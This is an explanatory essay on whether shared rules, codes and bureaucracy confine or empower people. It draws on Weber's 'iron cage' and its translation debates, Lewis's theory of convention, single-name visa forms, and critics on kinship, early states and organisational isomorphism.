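# Iron cage or exoskeleton: whether shared rules and categories free people or confine them

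## What the dispute is about

People who act together rely on shared categories, norms and rules. They use the same words for the same things, fill in the same forms, hold jobs with known duties and drive on the same side of the road. Social theorists disagree about whether this frees people or confines them. The sociologist Max Weber compared modern organisation to a casing as hard as steel, an image known in English as the "iron cage". In *How to Evolve an Iron Cage*, the linguist N. J. Enfield (2026) argued that shared codes narrow life in every society, modern or not, but that one could equally call the result a "powered exoskeleton", an outer frame that gives its wearers added strength. The question now extends to AI systems, which have begun to do some of the classifying, translating and deciding inside institutions.

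### A form with two name boxes

People who apply for a visa to the United States fill in an online form, the DS-160. They must answer in English, and the software rejects any application with a mandatory question left blank. This strictness also helps applicants. The U.S. Department of State's *DS-160* help page gives the example of a business traveller who names the embassy in one city on his form, then has to leave at short notice for another city and applies at the consulate there. Staff who weren't expecting him can retrieve the form from its barcode and process it without further explanation, because his answers are in the same fields as everyone else's.

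Two of those boxes are for surnames and given names, and some people have only one name. The State Department tells them to enter it as the surname and to write "FNU", for "first name unknown", as the given name. Texas Standard reported that among Afghan immigrants FNU passes from the visa to the green card, the driver's licence, the car insurance and the bank account, and that whole families end up with different last names and the same first name. A photograph in ABC10's *Name change helps immigrants reclaim identity in a new land* shows one of these immigrants, a woman called Zulaikha, with a green card in the name of FNU Zulaikha.

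Alberta Education's *Last Name* standard reverses the American rule, putting the single name in the first-name box and "LNU" in the last-name box, so a clerk comparing the same person's American and Albertan files box by box would find no match. Air Canada's *Surname and Given Name* page warns that, with exceptions for residents and a few others, the United Arab Emirates refuses entry to travellers whose documents show a single name, even if the ticket includes FNU.

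### Why a convention holds

For matching files, it matters much more that every office puts the single name in the same box than which box it is. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which each person does best by matching what the others do, and more than one match would work. The usual example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each keep to the left or to the right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. If they choose differently, each gets 0. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

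| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers have no time to negotiate, but with a convention they don't need to, since each already expects the other to keep to the usual side. If that side is the right, a driver who alone moves to the left sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to move. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium because no player can do better by changing their choice while the others keep theirs. "Both left" is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't favour one over the other.

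*Convention for One* (2026) uses this game to explain the account of convention that still dominates philosophy, which comes from David Lewis's 1969 book. For Lewis, a convention is a solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it is arbitrary in that another solution would have worked. His full definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds further conditions. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. Everyone wants general conformity as long as nearly all the others conform, and would have wanted conformity to some rival pattern if nearly all had followed that instead. Everyone knows all this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

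How strongly a convention constrains someone depends on how many others follow it. If a driver expects a share *p* of oncoming cars to keep right, then the driver can expect to pass a share *p* of them safely by keeping right and 1 − *p* by keeping left. Switching to the left therefore makes sense only when *p* is below one half, that is, once most other drivers have already switched.

A convention can be stable without being good or fair. If the table gave drivers 2 each for matching on the right and still gave them 1 each for matching on the left, a lone driver who moved to the right in a country where everyone keeps left would still fall from 1 to 0. The Encyclopedia's entry has a game in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. A meal together at Luigi's is worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other, and at Fabio's the payoffs are reversed.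 Once they always meet at Luigi's, the diner who gets 1 cannot do better by going to Fabio's alone, because a meal alone is worth 0. People with a single name are in roughly that diner's position. The two-box form suits them worse than it suits others, but an applicant who refuses to fill it in gets no visa.

People sometimes keep a convention they could manage without, because it saves effort. *Convention for One* mentions pedestrians, who could dodge each other case by case but find it less tiring to keep to one side. A visa office could likewise interview every applicant from scratch, but that would take much longer.

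### Codes, common ground, norms and institutions

A code is a fixed convention of signs and rules that people learn and share to coordinate. English vocabulary is a code, and so are the boxes and abbreviations on the DS-160. Enfield stresses that people have to learn a code before it is useful to them, even if they learn it on the job. A consular officer understands "FNU", but a bank clerk who has never seen the abbreviation may take it for a name.

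People rarely interpret a code by itself. They also draw on common ground, the background knowledge they take each other to share. Enfield borrows an example from linguistics, the sentence "Coffee would keep me awake." A student with an essay to finish would say this to accept a cup, while a guest on the way to bed would say it to decline one. The listener works out which answer is meant from what both people know.

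In offices there is often little common ground, because the person who reads a file has never met the person it describes. Hanson (2025), in *Client with one name only*, a thread on the support forum of HM Land Registry in Britain, asked how to enter a client with one name in software that had two mandatory name fields. A member of staff told him to enter "none" as the first name and, if he could, to add a cover note explaining the situation, which would supply the common ground that the fields could not. Six weeks later Hanson asked again, because he now had to run a bankruptcy search, which did not accept a cover letter. He was advised to enter "none" again and trust that the system searched by surname alone.

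The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. A norm adds an "ought" to a convention, which is only a regularity in behaviour. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes an account on which people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks a convention goes against what everybody else expects and wants, and meets with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that either can exist without the other. People could in principle keep a convention without ever enforcing it, and they can recognise a rule that hardly anyone still obeys, such as sending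 a thank-you note after a dinner party.

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules by which people coordinate, such as a court, a firm or a market. Institutions are made partly of conventions and norms, but a collection of these is not enough to make an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the example of driving on the left, calling a certain country "Australia" and eating with chopsticks, which are conventions but do not together form an institution. They lack a structure of roles that depend on one another. In a consulate, by contrast, the officer cannot hold the interview until the applicant has submitted the form, and both roles outlast the people who fill them.

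### Three things called freedom

Much of the quarrel over cages and exoskeletons comes from the word "free", which covers at least three different things.

One sense of freedom is having many options. Any traffic rule takes an option away, and so does any form with fixed boxes. If freedom is measured by counting a person's options, shared rules nearly always reduce it, at least on a first count.

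Freedom can also mean the power to carry out a plan. If every driver chose which side of the road to use, drivers would have more options, but a journey across the country would be slow and frightening. A rule that removes one option makes the journey practical. The business traveller benefits in the same way. He cannot describe himself as he likes, but he can walk into a consulate in an unfamiliar city and have his case dealt with. Not everyone gains this power equally from shared rules. The passenger with a single name whom the Emirates turn away loses both the option of being recorded as she is and the power to make the trip.

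The remaining sense of freedom is being able to question one's own goals. A person might have a wide choice of careers, and the means to succeed in any of them, without ever asking whether that kind of success is worth having. Enfield closes his article by claiming that culture is there to tell people what to do, how to do it, "and even what to want". If he is right, more options and more power would not be enough to make people free in this sense, because they would only help people pursue wants they had adopted from those around them.

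Enfield writes that whether shared rules and categories are a cage or an exoskeleton is a matter of mindset, but that seems too hasty. One observer can report that a form takes away options and another that it adds power, and both can be right. Which of these freedoms to care about is a matter of values, but one can find out how much of each a given rule adds or removes, and for whom.

### Three ways a code might limit understanding

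A separate claim is that codes affect a person's understanding (what they can notice, distinguish, conceive and question), as distinct from what they are permitted to do. This claim has three versions of different strength, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest version concerns what people can say to others. An action directed at other people works only if it is legible, meaning that they can interpret it and respond to it. Hanson's client was not fully legible to the Land Registry's software, but the staff understood the idea of a person with one name as soon as Hanson explained it in two sentences. By itself, a missing box shows only a limit on what people can communicate through the form.

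A stronger version of the claim is that categories affect what gets noticed. In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Star (2010) studied boxes such as "none of the above" and "not elsewhere classified", which hold information that fits nowhere else. When she wrote, the standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 such categories for jobs with too few holders to count separately. Star pointed out that a rule of that kind would put "Prime Minister" in a residual category. She also gave the more serious example of AIDS, which had the early name "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not fit that name, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained unexplained cases for several years. This is good evidence that a category can steer the attention of health agencies, but weaker evidence that it limits what individuals notice, because a doctor treating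 such a patient may well have noticed what the statistics had no place for.

The strongest version is that a code limits what people can think at all. Heylighen comes close to this in *The Self-Organization of Coordinating Codes*, a reply to Enfield, when he writes that the categories people distinguish and the rules they have learned limit their reasoning. His example is the inference that a dog is warm-blooded because it is a mammal and mammals are warm-blooded. Someone without the category "mammal" could not reason this way, though they could still feel that the dog is warm by touching it.

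The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a more extreme case, an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge meant it as an objection to Lewis, because these people follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. The story also shows how people might live under the strongest limit without experiencing it as one. But their belief comes from their religion, and Burge assumes they could have learned a different language with about the same effort. They haven't thought of an alternative, but they may still be able to.

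### The positions and where they part

Weber attributed the confinement to modern, calculating organisation. Some of his critics reply that older societies confined their members more tightly, and others that organisations grow alike for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Enfield attributes the confinement to shared codes themselves, and so finds it in every society. On the exoskeleton view, the most important effect of shared rules is that they let people do together what none could do alone. Heylighen hopes that AI and the web will take over holding the codes and largely free people from them. Others worry that AI systems will apply existing categories more widely than clerks did, and with fewer exceptions. *How to Evolve an Evolvable Iron Cage* (This View of Life, 2026) argues that a culture can build its codes to be easy to revise.

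Enfield, Heylighen and the This View of Life commentary all accept that codes both restrict and enable people. The remaining disagreements are narrower. They are about how old the confinement is, what causes it, and whether codes affect thought or only speech and attention. People also disagree about what is lost by leaving or changing a code, whether AI will widen or narrow the range of what people think, and how much of the confinement better design could remove without losing the coordination that the rules were for.

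## Weber's view: modern organisation as a casing of steel

Max Weber (1864–1920) thought the confinement was modern and had a particular history. He told the first part of that history in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), an essay on how a religious discipline helped produce the modern economy. Over the next fifteen years he extended the argument to bureaucracy and came to think socialism would make the confinement worse.

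### From a calling to a compulsion

Asceticism is self-denial for religious ends. Monks practised it in monasteries, and the Puritans, strict Protestants in seventeenth-century England, did so at work. The Puritans believed that God had given each person a calling, an occupation in which to serve him, and they worked hard and methodically. Weber argued that this habit of rational conduct became a basic element of capitalism, and of modern culture generally. He found the same attitude to work in Benjamin Franklin's writings, where it had lost its religious basis.

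Weber closes the essay by describing how the habit became compulsory: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Puritan discipline helped to build the modern economic order, which now depends on machine production and determines the lives of everyone born into it, including people with no interest in making money. Weber supposed this might continue until the last ton of coal was gone. On his account, the Puritan minister Richard Baxter had taught that a believer should wear the care for possessions like a light cloak that could be thrown off at any moment. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel.

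The cloak image is largely Weber's own. Brühlmeier (2024), in *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“*, searched for the sentence in both the abridged edition of Baxter that Weber probably used and the full text, and found it in neither. The nearest passage tells readers to keep earthly things loose about them like upper garments, and a German translation that Weber may also have used has a cloak at that point. The image is therefore fair to Baxter, though it is not a quotation. More seriously, a removable cloak implies a free choice, and Brühlmeier suspects that Weber never really credited the Puritans with one. People who believed that God required them to work were hardly free to stop. If he is right, Weber is contrasting a compulsion that people endorsed with one that they merely live under.

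Modern people can't throw the casing off because it no longer depends on what they believe. Weber wrote that capitalism rests on mechanical foundations and no longer needs religious support. Losing his faith took away a Puritan's reason for working as he did, but modern employees have to earn a living even if they see no higher point in their jobs. Earlier in the essay, Weber called the economy an immense cosmos that people are born into and cannot alter, at least as individuals. An employee can't change it alone, much as a driver can't switch to the right in a country where everyone else keeps left.

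Weber did not claim that religion alone explained capitalism. He wrote that he had traced Protestantism's influence on only one point, and that someone still had to study how economic conditions had shaped Protestantism. He also left open whether new prophets would arise or old ideals revive. If neither happened, he expected "mechanized petrification" and people he described as "specialists without spirit, sensualists without heart", who would imagine that they had reached a level of civilisation never known before.

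### Bureaucracy as a machine

Brühlmeier counts 17 uses of *Gehäuse* ("casing") in all of Weber's work and shows that its meaning changed over time. In 1905 the casing stood for capitalism. In 1906, writing about Russia, Weber described a casing for a new bondage, which the masses would move into once they had become compliant. In a preface from the end of his life, the casing is an organisation of trained officials that encloses political, technical and economic life together.

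Weber's fullest account of such officials is in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published after his death. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe that account as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for comparison with real offices. In this model, each official has a fixed area of competence, and higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals from the public. Officials have specialised training and work full time. They work from written files and apply general rules that a newcomer can learn. A superior appoints them, and they draw a salary and expect a career. Unlike a vassal, who owed loyalty to a lord, they owe it to the purpose of the office. The traveller who turned up at an unexpected consulate benefited from most of this, because neither the file nor the rules depended on who was at the counter.

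Weber contrasted bureaucracy with patrimonial rule, under which a ruler governs through personal servants and settles matters by granting privileges and favours case by case. He also contrasted it with administration by notables, respected local people who work unpaid in their spare time. He thought bureaucracy was superior to both, as a machine is superior to handwork. It is faster and more precise, it keeps going when individuals leave, and for complicated tasks it often costs less than unpaid work.

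The main reason for this advantage is that the rules are calculable. If officials decide "without regard for persons", people can predict their decisions, and capitalist firms need that predictability to plan. Mass democracy adds to the demand, because citizens who want equality before the law object to officials deciding case by case. Impersonal treatment can feel cold, but it protects people who have no connections. Weber knew that the same apparatus can obstruct a decision suited to an individual case, which is what matters most to an applicant who has one name and must fill in two name boxes. He mentioned this problem in a parenthesis and said that it did not belong in the present context.

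He also thought that a fully developed bureaucracy was practically indestructible. The official depends on it for a livelihood and is only a small part of a mechanism that he cannot start or stop. The public depends on it too, because nobody can improvise a replacement for trained specialists, and chaos follows if they stop work. Weber argued that burning the files would not abolish domination, as followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped, because the habit of obeying the accustomed rules would survive the documents. The apparatus also does not depend on who is in charge. An army that occupies a country need only change the top officials, and when Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had trained to depend on him carried on without him.

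### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber called the wider process rationalization, the spread of calculation, system and impersonal rule through a society. Whether the outcome is rational depends on which of two standards is used. An office, a legal system or an economy is formally rational to the extent that people can calculate and predict how it will operate. In the economy, formal rationality goes furthest in capital accounting. Substantive rationality concerns whether the outcome serves some ultimate value, such as equality or the salvation of souls, so people with different values can reach opposite verdicts on the same office. Elwell's *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)* quotes Weber's admission that this second concept is "full of ambiguities".

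Suppose a welfare office pays a benefit to every family whose income falls below a fixed line. Anyone can check who qualifies, so the scheme is formally rational. But if its purpose is to prevent hunger and a family just above the line goes hungry, the office has failed that purpose even though it followed its rule. An official with the power to make exceptions could feed the family, but other applicants could no longer predict what the office would decide, and some officials would make exceptions for their friends. An institution can therefore do better at applying predictable rules while doing worse at achieving its purpose, or the reverse, and neither standard is simply the better one.

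Elwell equates formal rationality with a person's choice of effective means to a goal, but it helps to keep the two apart because Weber's formal rationality is mostly a property of institutions. A clerk who applies a rule from habit, with no goal in mind, still helps to make the office predictable. The distinction also helps summarise *The Protestant Ethic*. Puritans were methodical for the sake of a religious value, and this methodical conduct persisted in the economy they helped to build after the value had gone.

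### The casing of future bondage

Weber took these ideas into politics in a Vienna debate, published in English as *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”* (1909), with social reformers who wanted the state to run more of the economy. He granted that bureaucracy was technically superior and that able and honourable people worked at the top of the German civil service, but he worried about its effect on character. He told the reformers that rational calculation was turning workers into small cogs, and preparing them to feel like cogs and ask only how to become bigger ones. He described people who needed nothing but order and would be helpless without it. He believed nobody could stop this development, so he asked what could protect the rest of humanity from this "partitioning of the soul".

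He gave a fuller answer in *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1917). He wrote that a machine is "congealed spirit", a product of human thought whose fixed form now determines the working day of those who operate it. He saw bureaucratic organisation, with its specialised training, regulations and ranks, as a living machine of the same kind. He thought the two were together building the casing of a future bondage, in which people might have to submit as powerlessly as the peasants of ancient Egypt.

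That prediction depends on people coming to regard good administration, in the purely technical sense, as the ultimate and only value by which to settle their affairs. By that standard, bureaucracy would beat any alternative, because nothing else provides for people's needs so efficiently. In the language of *Economy and Society*, the danger arises when a society stops applying any substantive standard and judges its institutions by formal rationality alone.

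Weber thought socialism would leave the steel casing of industrial work intact, because state officials would run the firms once private capitalism was abolished. He saw no appreciable difference between the lives of workers and clerks in the Prussian state's mines and railways and the lives of those in large private companies. He thought the state's workers were less free, since they had no hope of winning a fight against the state bureaucracy and no other authority to turn to. Public and private bureaucracies could check each other as long as they remained separate, but a merger would put everyone under a single hierarchy.

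*Parliament and Government in Germany* uses history to support the claim that bureaucracy is inescapable. In China, Egypt, the later Roman Empire and Byzantium, bureaucracy disappeared only when the whole culture around it did. Four empires are weak evidence for a general law, and Weber called their administrations highly irrational by modern standards. His better argument is that people come to depend on bureaucracy. Once trained specialists organise the supply of even the most basic needs, people can't remove the specialists without losing those supplies.

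Weber accepted all this and proposed remedies that worked around it. He wanted to keep rival bureaucracies in existence, and he wanted political leaders of a different type from officials. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as though he agreed with it. A political leader who did the same would deserve contempt, because he has to take personal responsibility for a cause and resign if he can't pursue it. Weber blamed Germany's failures before the war on government by men with the outlook of officials.

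A monarch could not supply the missing leadership, because he is an amateur among experts and has to rely on officials' own reports to check on them. Weber looked instead to a strong parliament, whose members would learn to lead by competing for real power and whose committees could verify what ministers told them. These measures determine who directs the apparatus and who watches it, but they do little for the clerk who applies the rules or the person the rules don't fit. Weber did not ask, as later researchers on "enabling" bureaucracy did, whether an office could write its rules differently.

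Weber also saw ways for individuals to find relief from the casing, though these would leave it in place. Brühlmeier points to an essay on religion in which Weber treats art and erotic love as the two worldly forces that can still take a person out of rational routine.

### Cage or shell

English readers know the casing as an iron cage because the American sociologist Talcott Parsons called it that in his 1930 translation. Baehr (2001) argues in *The “Iron Cage” and the “Shell as Hard as Steel”* that the phrase misleads. Parsons gave different accounts of where he had found it. In 1975 he did not remember being aware of John Bunyan's use of the phrase, but in 1979 he was fairly sure he had consulted Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, a Puritan allegory of 1678. The man in Bunyan's iron cage has turned away from God, knows what he has lost, and is in despair.

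Weber's "specialists without spirit" are versions of the Last Man, Friedrich Nietzsche's picture of a comfortable and mediocre humanity that thinks itself happy. Parsons hid the allusion by translating Weber's "last men" as "last stage". Such people accept the casing willingly and do not experience their condition as a punishment.

The word *Gehäuse* can mean a shell, a casing or a housing. Baehr prefers "shell", partly because Weber's image begins with a cloak, which people wear, unlike a cage. People can also escape from a cage, but Weber thought the order he was describing was inescapable. Most importantly, a cage takes away people's liberty but leaves them and their powers otherwise unchanged, whereas a shell is part of the creature that lives in it. The image of a shell therefore suggests that modern capitalism has produced a new kind of being.

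The cage and the shell imply different things about what people inside modern organisation can understand. If it is a cage, they can still notice what it does to them, and imagine and want other arrangements, but they cannot act on what they see. One would expect frustration, evasion and a rush to leave whenever that became possible. If it is a shell, the organisation has changed what people notice and want, so one would expect them to be content, and the chance to leave would make little difference. Reforms that widen people's options would help those in a cage, but people in a shell would also have to recover an interest in questioning their own goals.

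The Vienna speech supports the shell interpretation, since Weber complained there that workers were coming to feel like cogs. His only evidence was his impression of young civil servants and students. His words fit people who have stopped asking what their work is for at least as well as people who can no longer ask. If people have only stopped asking, their habits and wishes have changed, and a crisis or a new prophet might reverse that. Weber did not show in the speech that what they were able to think had changed.

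Baehr argues partly from the metal: iron is an element, while steel is a manufactured product of the industrial age, hard but capable of flexibility, and so a better emblem of modern capitalism. Weber's usage gives this argument little support. Brühlmeier observes that Weber also called the heroic Puritan merchants "steel-hard" earlier in *The Protestant Ethic*, and that in 1917 he wrote of an *ehernes* casing, an old word for bronze or iron. "Shell" is a problem because Weber wrote that the spirit of asceticism had escaped from the *Gehäuse*, and that no one knew who would live in it in future. This makes sense of a building but is hard to picture with a part of one's own body. The translation of Weber's wartime articles has "housing", which suits these sentences better than "cage" or "shell".

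Baehr considers the objection that his reading turns Weber into an enemy of capitalism who foresaw the decline of the West. The sociologist Guenther Roth regards *The Protestant Ethic* as a call to Germans to face the modern economy and make use of it. Baehr agrees that Weber did not condemn capitalism wholesale. He thinks Weber feared people living off unearned income, conformity to rules, and the spread of bureaucracy into every part of life.

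The other objection comes from Richard Swedberg, who thinks the image expresses the suffering of industrial workers. Baehr doubts this because for most of his life Weber showed little concern for the condition of ordinary people and cared more about whether a society still produced excellence. The Vienna speech supports Baehr on this point, since Weber deplored the sort of people workers were becoming and did not mention their hardship.

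The image of the steel casing may not have a single meaning. Douglass (2016), in *“Shell as Hard as Steel” (Or, “Iron Cage”)*, notes that it has no commonly accepted sense, partly because other scholars have used it creatively and partly because Weber himself used the German terms in various ways. The image can also make Weber's picture of society seem too static. According to *From Rationality to Subjectivity* (1997), an essay in *Partisan Review*, Weber saw societies as loosely connected domains, such as law, religion and the family, that compete with one another and change at different speeds. On that view, a person might encounter the casing at work and something quite different at home or in church.

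### Jaspers and the casing of a worldview

The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who admired Weber, applied the idea of the *Gehäuse* to the mind rather than society. In his *Psychology of Worldviews* (1919) he used the word more than 150 times, by Brühlmeier's count. For Jaspers, a worldview is a casing that partly captures a person's mental life and that the person partly builds. He thought people want one because they can't live with open questions alone. They want recipes for action, which a casing supplies as principles, proofs and duties that seem to hold for everyone.

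A casing of this kind begins to dissolve when someone realises, perhaps in a crisis, that the beliefs and ways of living they took for granted are only one possibility among others. As it dissolves, they start building another. Jaspers did not think that anyone could live without one.

Brühlmeier regards this as a different idea under a borrowed name, since Weber's casing consists of institutions and Jaspers's of an individual's habits of thought. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because a person can loosen a worldview by questioning it, but an applicant who questions the two-box name form still has to fill it in. The shell reading of Weber brings the two ideas closer together. If organisations also shape what their members want, then questioning those wants would remove part of the casing, even if the forms and the payroll stayed the same.

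### What is history and what is judgment

Weber's argument is strongest when offices are quick, honest and competent. The better a bureaucracy works, the more people depend on it, the less reason they have to object, and the easier it becomes to treat smooth administration as the purpose of public life. Examples of rules that help people therefore do not refute him. A critic would have to show that people who live by such rules keep asking what the rules are for, and can act on the answer.

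Much of Weber's argument is historical, and evidence could count against it. He claimed that Puritan discipline helped to form modern habits of work, that bureaucracy outperforms the alternatives, and that a society that comes to depend on bureaucracy cannot get rid of it. He gave the least support for his claim that life inside large organisations changes what people want. Critics dispute several of these claims.

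The value judgment is that an orderly, well-supplied and contented population could still have lost something important. Directly after the sentence about specialists without spirit, Weber stopped, saying he had reached "the world of judgments of value and of faith", which did not belong in a historical discussion. He was more open in his inaugural lecture of 1895, which Baehr quotes. There he said that we are stirred by the question of what kind of people future generations will be, not by the question of their well-being. Someone who puts well-being first could accept all of Weber's history and feel no alarm.

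In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Douglass (2018) infers two reasons for Weber's view. People in the casing cannot control their own fate, and they pursue ever more efficient means as though efficiency were an end in itself. The second reason should trouble even readers who do not share Weber's taste for heroic individuals. Weber held that being rational means above all pursuing aims that one has consciously chosen on their merits. By that standard, a society that perfects its procedures without choosing its aims is irrational.

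## Critics who dispute how old the cage is and what builds it

Weber dated the casing to the rise of modern capitalism and explained its grip mainly by how well bureaucracy performs. Critics dispute both the date and the explanation.

### The cage of kinship

In *The Social Cage*, the sociologists Alexandra Maryanski and Jonathan Turner (1992) sort societies by how people get their living. In their scheme, hunter-gatherers lived in loose groups, people who gardened with hand tools lived in a "cage of kinship", and the peasants of agrarian states lived in a "cage of power". Industrial society let people out. If modern society is a cage at all, they write, it has "widely spaced bars and an open door". Enfield, who cites them against Weber, attaches the cage of power to modern life, but their chapter on it is about agrarian societies. Maryanski and Turner are therefore further from Weber than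 Enfield's summary suggests.

Kinship restricts people most where they belong to a group through only one parent's line. Descent can then determine where they live, which land they may use, whom they may marry and whose quarrels they must join. In such a village, the same relatives may be a person's employer, landlord, court and family, whereas a modern employee who falls out with a manager can look for another job and still have a home and a family.

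Maryanski and Turner support this by comparing known types of society and by comparing humans with living apes. From the apes, they infer that humans descend from animals with weak social ties and still prefer autonomy. Their later book, *Origin of Societies by Natural Selection*, adds an account of how the mismatch arose, in which early hominids needed tighter groups than their forest ancestors to survive among large predators on open grassland. On this account, kinship, religion and the economy were never "natural" for an ape used to a "hang-loose forest lifestyle".

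The ape argument is the weaker of the two because living apes are our cousins, not our ancestors. In a review of *The Social Cage*, Udry (1994) described another way to look for human nature, which is to list whatever appears in every society. Anthropologists find kinship everywhere, so by that test it looks like part of human nature rather than a restraint on it. But the comparison of societies doesn't depend on the apes. Relatives who decide where someone lives and whom they marry leave that person few options, whether or not the arrangement suits our biology.

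### How early states closed off escape

The sociologist Michael Mann also dates a cage to thousands of years before capitalism. The passage Enfield quotes from him comes from a discussion of the first civilisations, although Enfield groups him with writers on modernity. In *The end of general social evolution*, a chapter of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), Mann writes that for 99 percent of their existence humans had no classes, states or even elites, as far as anyone can tell. This raises the question of why anyone came to put up with a permanent ruler.

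In his chapter on Mesopotamia, Mann estimates that civilisation arose independently about six times, perhaps as few as three or as many as ten, and connects these cases with farming on soil deposited by rivers. A family on such land could harvest far more than its neighbours in dry country and had put years of work into its fields and ditches. It would lose both by leaving. Mann calls this process social caging and argues that "the closing of the escape route" forced people to accept the state and its social ranks. In *The first empires of domination* he describes the cage as having two levels, because trade and other ties across the region reinforced the pull of the irrigated land. He adds that the cage also brought exponential growth in people's collective power.

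Six cases are few, and archaeologists can't interview the farmers, but *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) tests part of the story. The rivers of southern Iraq shifted course around 2850 BCE. Farmers on the abandoned stretches then needed canals, which were often too long for one community to build alone. The paper divides the region into five-kilometre squares and compares those that lost their river with those whose water supply didn't change, before and after the shift. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 13 percentage points, against an average of 6 percent. Canals and records of tribute also became more common.

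Allen and colleagues conclude that people formed the first governments to cooperate. An elite looking for something to tax would have preferred land that still had water. This conclusion fits Mann's account quite well, even though it seems to count against a cage. In Mann (1984), *The autonomous power of the state*, groups give a central authority resources because it is useful to them, and only later lose control of it. The Iraqi effect also appeared only where the population was already dense, and states were more likely to form where irrigation promised larger gains, which is where farmers had the most to lose by leaving.

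The study doesn't measure whether they could still leave a few generations later. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* (2017) argues that early states had to capture and hold much of their population. That is evidence of confinement, but it fits poorly with Mann's mechanism, because rulers would have needed less force if good land had been enough to keep people in place.

In *State and Empire in Early Mesopotamia*, Wang (2019) applies Mann's idea of caging to the region but also questions whether these early cities were states at all, since some scholars see them as clusters of households. Allen and colleagues describe a king who had no enforceable authority over individuals and worked through the heads of extended families. From day to day, an ordinary farmer probably still answered to a relative, as Maryanski and Turner would expect.

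### What a Weberian can say about age

Mann's own 1984 essay supplies the best reply by separating two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into daily life and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power, but he could use it only on people within his reach. Mann estimates that before Alexander the Great, armies in the Near East could march only 60 to 75 miles without support, so even the greatest rulers had to govern through local notables. In the twelfth century, the strongest European states absorbed less than 2 percent of what their economies produced.

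Modern democracies reverse the pattern. Their leaders can't execute opponents or seize their property, but the state can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day. Mann notes that such states are weak against dominant groups and strong against individuals. A person with a tax number can't escape official notice the way a peasant often could. If the casing is administration's reach into ordinary lives, Weber was right to call it modern.

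This is a better reply to the claim about agrarian states than to the claim about kinship, because relatives never needed roads or files to know what someone was doing. A state that reaches into every village can also protect people from their families, for instance by letting a daughter own land or refuse a marriage.

Weber did not think the past was free, either. His comparison with the peasants of ancient Egypt implies that a bureaucratic casing could be old. According to a 1997 talk in *Partisan Review*, he scorned his colleagues' romanticism about earlier times. He called it a "gross deception" to think anyone could now live without the achievements of the age of the Rights of Man.

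The meaning of "less bound" remains in dispute. The evidence in *The Social Cage* concerns people's options in whom they marry, where they live, and which groups they leave. On that measure, Maryanski and Turner have the better case, at least against a nostalgic version of Weber. But in 1905 Weber was worried about people who no longer ask what their work is for, and having options does little for people who have no wish to use them. Douglass takes this side and challenges the view that the freer and more experimental life of recent decades is an escape from the cage.

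Still, having more options probably affects how often people question their goals. Somebody who can move from a village to a city will meet people who live by other rules, and Jaspers thought that this kind of discovery loosens a worldview. But Maryanski and Turner infer from our ape ancestry that people prefer autonomy, which does not show that people habitually question their goals. Their evidence therefore does not ease Weber's fear that people will stop doing so.

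### Growing alike for the sake of legitimacy

The dispute about causes begins with the gap between an organisation's formal structure and how the work is done. Dobbin recounts that the sociologist Philip Selznick and his students had found that much of what matters in organisations follows no formal rule, and that managers often subvert official goals to pursue their own. If the formal structure doesn't run the work, why do organisations devote so much to it?

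John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, subtitled "Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony", that an organisation needs outsiders such as funders, regulators, customers and courts to regard it as proper. It wins their confidence by adopting the departments, plans and procedures that its society associates with rational management, whether or not these improve the work. When the procedures would get in the way, it keeps them on paper and lets staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. For example, a school can certify its teachers and publish a curriculum while hardly anybody inspects what happens in the classroom.

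In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a title Douglass later reused, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) turned this into an account of why organisations in the same field grow alike, a process they called isomorphism. Both had seen examples of it. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes DiMaggio's work on performance venues in New England, which in the mid-nineteenth century offered both minstrel shows and Shakespeare readings. Over time the venues standardised their programmes, and elite and popular culture became separate.

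DiMaggio and Powell describe three routes to likeness. Coercive isomorphism comes from organisations that others depend on, above all the state. A charity hires an accountant because tax law requires proper accounts. Mimetic isomorphism is copying under uncertainty. In the late nineteenth century Japan's new government, unsure how to build a modern state, modelled its courts and police on those of France and its navy and postal service on Britain's. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. Managers who have taken the same courses and passed through the same recruiters bring the same ideas to every employer, until those who reach the top are, in their words, "virtually indistinguishable". (Enfield extends the argument from organisations to individuals.)

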